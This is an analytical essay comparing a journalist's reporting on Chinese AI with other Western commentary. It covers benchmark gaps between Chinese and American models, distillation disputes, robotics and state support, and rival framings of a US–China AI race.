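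This is also the most direct check on benchmaxxing, because CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that are not public. DeepSeek's own choice of tests made its lag look much shorter than the eight months CAISI estimated, which is what we'd expect if Zhang was right. But a company could get the same effect without tuning its model to the tests, by publishing only its best results. CAISI also found that DeepSeek cost less to run than a similarly capable American model on five of seven benchmarks, so some customers may have good reason to use a model that Zhang would not.

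Three months after the interview, Zhang's pessimism looked overdone. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the leading American models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). The blogger scaling01 was less impressed in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), noting that 24 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported tested vision or work as an agent, and none was a serious mathematics test. The blogger estimated that Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but about five months on Epoch's.

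Those figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Kimi K3, not how long China will need to match the best American model. scaling01 estimated that China would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its release, and the trend lines on Epoch's index never crossed. Kimi K3 was also weak at advanced hacking. UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, and it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code. The best American models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

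Still, a lag of five months is shorter than the earlier average of seven. Comparisons of open-weight and closed models also suggest a narrowing gap, although they are not strictly comparisons of China and America. The British institute put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

The American lead grew again in the autumn, partly because the tests changed. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it a score of 55 and fourth place in the world. Three days after the release, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, with 60% of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. The same model now scored 46, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, and the gap between open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12. These changes fit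 Zhang's account of benchmaxxing, since private tests are harder to tune for. But the new index also had different and harder tasks, and the two effects can't be separated from the published totals alone.

The later change is better evidence of a widening gap. In early December, Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had dropped to twelfth place, a score of 47. The gap had grown from 12 points to 18 in about six weeks on nearly the same index. Some of this may be due to timing, because American companies had just released several new models.

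Qi, an AI entrepreneur, suggests causes similar to Zhang's. Agents learn by attempting long tasks repeatedly, which takes a lot of computing power even if a laboratory has made pre-training cheap. American companies are also acting against distillation. In February, Anthropic said that teams connected with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Chinese companies have not confirmed all the details.

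Distillation can't fully explain how well Chinese models have done. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on two quiet months for Chinese models, She Zongming (2026) points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor even after American companies tightened their defences. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own designs. A commentator at Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that Kimi K3 was too close to the best American models for distillation alone to explain it.

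Qi's other cause is that American laboratories now use their own models to do AI research. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably for this reason. If that is right, the makers of the coding agents Zhang admired are using them to build better ones, and a lead could grow by itself. Qi says there is not yet enough evidence that this has happened between the two countries.

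Zhang was right in April that Chinese models were further behind than their published scores implied. But his claim that the gap was widening was premature at best, because the lag probably shrank until July and the American gains since then cover only a few months.

### Robot makers

Zhang was more hopeful about embodied AI, which controls machines that act in the physical world, such as robots. He told Che that China's advantage is in manufacturing. Che had reported on a closely related subject for the Guardian the month before, and he spoke more freely about embodied AI than about language models. "My instinct is that China has an advantage here," Che said, because robots already work in so many places there and can collect data as they do. This is one of the few opinions about US–China competition that Che gives as his own.

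The lead he described did not extend to intelligence, because robots from Unitree, the best-known Chinese maker, lack what he called a brain, a model that connects what they see to what they should do. He said that when they dance at the Spring Festival, they follow rules that people have coded in advance. This slightly understates their abilities, since developers often use reinforcement learning to teach robots to balance and move, even if the choreography is fixed. But a robot can dance without being able to understand unfamiliar surroundings, such as a new kitchen.

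Zhang himself was less enthusiastic. Unitree builds excellent motors, so its robots move well, but he didn't think any company's robots were very good at handling objects. He also questioned why a robot needs to look like a person when a simpler machine could do many of the same jobs. The Stanford report that found near parity between language models also found that robots succeeded at only 12% of real-world tasks, according to Caixin Global. China can therefore lead in making robots even though nobody has yet built one that is very useful in the home.

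The state is more visible here than in Zhang's account of Seed. Research from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, points to strong state support for Chinese robotics and to the industry's dependence on Nvidia. Subsidies can help a company make motors and sell robots cheaply, but they do not quickly produce a substitute for Nvidia's chips and software. If Chinese companies add the "brain" that Che described, they will need more of the computing power that Zhang said was already scarce at ByteDance. American export controls could then slow the robot makers too.

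## How his reporting compares with other Western writing on China and AI

In 2023, Western journalists covering Chinese AI mostly tried to explain why China was behind. By 2026, some were asking whether China was about to win, and several researchers thought the idea of a single race was a mistake. Che went partly against this trend. In 2023 he was less certain than other writers that censorship would hold China back, and in 2026 he published an unusually gloomy account of a Chinese laboratory.

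### Censorship as a brake

Li Yuan, a columnist for The New York Times, asked in February 2023 why China had not invented ChatGPT, and blamed censorship and the government's heavy-handed treatment of private companies. In July 2024, Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* suggested that political control could do more than chip restrictions to tip "the global AI race America's way".

The evidence came from that week's Financial Times and Wall Street Journal. The CAC required companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers were safe. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the party. Axios reasoned that cleaning the data slowed training and that the work on guardrails took staff time and computing power. The figures show that the burden was real, but not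 how long it delayed any company.

Che had covered the same conflict 15 months earlier and drawn a more cautious conclusion. It has held up better than the forecast in Axios, because Chinese models improved a great deal while the rules stayed in force.

### Catching up

In November 2025, John Thornhill of the Financial Times and Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review published an exchange on whether China was about to win the race. Two months later, Time published Charlie Campbell's *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future* (2026). Campbell accepts that America has better chips and more private capital, but thinks real-world adoption may decide the outcome. China has more than 5,300 AI companies, and Baidu's driverless taxis complete 250,000 rides a week, about as many as their American rival Waymo. MiniMax aims to match OpenAI's services at around a tenth of the cost.

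In this article, the state mostly gives companies financial support. The robot maker Agibot has rent-free premises in Shanghai, and a chip company can deduct $1.2 million from its taxable income for every $1 million it spends on development. Regulators help too. Xpeng, which makes electric cars and robots, needed new rules for its flying car, including how many wheels the landing module should have, and its founder says that meetings with several ministries worked well. By contrast, the authorities shut down Xu Liang's chatbot within days. Both accounts can be true, because a chatbot can make political statements, such as about the war in Ukraine, while a flying car doesn't raise that problem.

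Campbell relies heavily on founders, who have products to sell. One of them, MiniMax head Yan Junjie, says his real competitors are the technology giants, "not just the Chinese ones, but globally". Zhang Chi, an engineer who had just quit, doubted such claims when he spoke to Che three months later. Their positions make both men poor judges of the whole industry but bias them in opposite directions, so it helps to read the two pieces together.

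Campbell and Che both also wrote about Song-Chun Zhu. Zhu told Campbell that large language models need enormous amounts of data to do small tasks, and that his own approach would do large tasks with little data. His institute has built TongTong, an AI character who lives in a virtual city and has her own motives. Zhu claims that she reasons as well as a six-year-old. Campbell himself says that TongTong has "already proved more intuitive than big data models", but cites no test. Che got a much less flattering picture of Zhu's approach from Zhang, a former member of staff who had watched the institute's teams switch to transformers. Zhang told Che in the Into Asia interview that a colleague's modified version of Claude Code was called TongTong, after the institute's brand, though this doesn't mean that Zhu's character runs on an American model.

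Evan Osnos of The New Yorker spent ten days in Beijing for "The Future, Made in China", published in the summer of 2026. He argues that America is retreating just as decades of Chinese state investment pay off, according to Axios's summary, *New Yorker: China races to own the industries of the future* (2026). China makes about 70% of the world's drones, electric vehicles, lithium-ion batteries and solar cells. Osnos said on Fresh Air's *Has the U.S. lost its dominance to China?* that China now wants to repeat this with AI, biotechnology and robotics by pouring resources into American inventions until other countries depend on Chinese suppliers.

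Osnos is careful about what his hosts show him. He visited a Xiaomi car factory where 200 robots help finish a car every 76 seconds, and told Fresh Air that while there he was aware of both "the reality in front of you and the propaganda around you". In a convenience store, a robot tried to sell him a sausage that it had dropped back into the machine. The episode is consistent with Che's remark that Unitree's robots lack a brain.

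Osnos also writes about national power, which Che did not ask Zhang about. Rush Doshi, a China specialist at Georgetown University, told Osnos that losing AI, biotechnology and robotics to China would "irreversibly change the balance of power". Doshi's forecast covers three industries at once, so it gives little idea of what a lead in AI alone would do.

### Several races

Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, objects most directly to the idea of a single race. In a March 2026 Brookings commentary, *China is running multiple AI races*, he argues that American companies are focused on AGI while Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and physical products. American export controls and Chinese policy both push the Chinese companies in that direction. In written testimony to Congress the next month, Chan said that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers (Chan, 2026).

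On efficiency, Chan points to two techniques used in Chinese models. Some models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Others are quantized, which means they store their numbers less precisely. Going from 16 bits per number to 8 halves the memory a model needs, and Moonshot trained a model to run at 4 bits. On adoption, Chan notes that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Chan's examples of physical products include a ByteDance phone whose assistant can operate other companies' apps, though such phones have had trouble getting access to WeChat.

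Zhang's account does not fit this well. He told Che that running models costs companies more than training them, and that they mostly respond by "adding more cards", meaning chips. He thought better algorithms could save a lot of money, and had gone back to a university to work on them. He agreed with Che's suggestion that Chinese companies were so focused on catching up that they overlooked other approaches. Chan's examples of efficient models come from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba, so the two may be describing different companies. But in Zhang's account, ByteDance was in the same race as the leading American companies and trying to catch up with fewer chips.

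Chan put the objection more bluntly in June on a Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), saying that the idea of a race "flattens everything". The other guest, R. David Edelman, a former Obama official, agreed that the idea is too simple. But he thought that a race really is a political and economic imperative in China, while in America it is more often a justification that people add to a policy afterwards. Edelman's position is almost the opposite of the view that only Americans are racing.

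A writer can also reject the idea of a single AI race and still see just as much competition between the US and China. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, which means America has more races it could lose. These include races to bring AI into national security organisations and to shape the technology other countries use.

### Diffusion and Jeffrey Ding's objection

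Hao Chen of Harvard's Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia and Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School make the strongest case for diffusion in their paper "China's Diffusion-Forward AI Strategy". In the institute's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen says the US and China are fighting "multiple wars at once", and that the one over language models is not decisive.

They describe an institutional system in which Beijing sets goals, local governments take them up, state investors put money into companies that apply AI, and large manufacturers such as BYD then agree to use the products. Several makers of humanoid robots have already produced more than 1,000 units. Hao Chen argues that a country with better models but no such system would not automatically get AI into its factories. Export controls may have helped China build this system, since domestic suppliers' share of its AI chip market rose from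 under 10% before 2022 to nearly 50% three years later. Hao Chen also says DeepSeek V4 is now optimised for Huawei's chips, a possibility Che had raised with Zhang.

In this account, the state is a powerful investor but not an especially wise one. Once a technology becomes a national campaign, officials can invest recklessly and build far too much capacity, as they did with solar panels. Hao Chen also admits that better models may be the most important factor, because models trained on text hold back today's robots.

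Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, agrees that diffusion matters most but thinks China is bad at it. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he argues that America rose between 1870 and 1914 more by spreading machine tools through almost every branch of industry than by leading in new fields like electricity and chemicals. China, by contrast, came 83rd in an international index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States. In 2018 over 85% of American firms used cloud computing, more than double the Chinese rate. China also had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States. Ding adds that the rules Che reported on in April 2023 could slow adoption as well as research, because companies find it harder to release a product that censors must be able to trust.

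Much of this evidence is old. The figures on small firms' use of the cloud date from 2013, and those on industrial robots from around 2019. China now installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, according to Osnos, but a country with so many factories could do that even if most of its firms had none. Some of Hao Chen's own evidence also supports Ding. About eight rich cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, account for the overwhelming majority of China's AI firms and investment, and a few thousand humanoid robots is a very small number for an economy the size of China's.

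Ding is interested in ordinary businesses, while Hao Chen and Rithmire look mainly at leading manufacturers and the officials behind them. A recent survey of how many small Chinese firms use AI every week would be better evidence of whether China is still behind than another count of robots or downloads. Without one, Ding's doubts seem reasonable to us, but his numbers are too old to show that it is. He still held this view in January 2026, when he told Campbell that the United States was "very well positioned" for what would be "a diffusion marathon".

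### Where Che is typical and where he differs

| Work | Being ahead means | The state is mainly | Main sources | The race is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che, 2023 articles | Better chatbots | A censor | An engineer, policy analysts, his own test | Asserted in passing |
| Che, Into Asia interview | Matching American frontier models | In the background | One former ByteDance engineer | Assumed in the questions |
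| Li, 2023 | Inventing the next ChatGPT | A censor and controller | – | Assumed |
| Axios, 2024 | Developing models faster | An organiser and censor | Other newspapers | Asserted |
| Campbell | Wide adoption | A funder | Founders, Zhu | Asserted |
| Osnos | Dominating whole industries | An investor | Executives, scientists, a retired colonel | Mostly reported |
| Chan, for Brookings | Efficiency, adoption, physical products | A guide and funder | Company products and research | Split into several |
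| Hao Chen and Rithmire | Diffusion | An investor and mobiliser | Company cases, local officials | Split into several |
| Ding | Diffusion | A funder and an obstacle | History, surveys, indexes | Accepted, but redefined |

Che is most like other Western writers when he measures China's progress against American AI companies. In 2023 he and Olivia Wang compared Ernie with ChatGPT, and in 2026 he wanted to know how far ByteDance was behind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Campbell, Chan and Hao Chen would all say that this leaves out much of what China is good at. Che comes closest to them on robots, where he thinks China has an advantage.

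Che differs most from the other writers in whom he listens to and for how long. Campbell and Osnos quote many people briefly, so readers learn what founders and officials want to say about Chinese AI. Che let one fairly junior researcher describe a year of work in detail. This kind of evidence is rare in the other works, but it is narrow, and readers learn almost nothing from it about hospitals or factories, which matter most to the writers on diffusion.

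Che also offers no policy advice in the interview. Chan wants Washington to support open models, and Hao Chen wants it to retrain workers and help American robotics companies. Both therefore have to say what the competition is for, but Che can avoid doing so by asking questions.

### Responses to his AI reporting

Few people have responded in print to Che's reporting on AI, and those who have mostly repeat it. Futurism covered his April 2023 article and highlighted Matt Sheehan's point about the tension between two of the party's goals. It added only that nobody yet knew whether chatbot makers could comply. Mind Matters (2023) retold the Ernie test as an example of censorship. Neither challenged his facts or discussed his view of an AI race.

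There seems to be no substantial published critique of the Guardian features or the ByteDance interview. Osnos's article, by contrast, soon led to interviews on Fresh Air and Sinica, a podcast about China that praised it as more than "another breathless account" of Chinese technology. The lack of criticism of Che's work is therefore weak evidence that his reporting is right. Zhang's claims about training times and distillation, in particular, have had little public scrutiny from people who could confirm or correct them.
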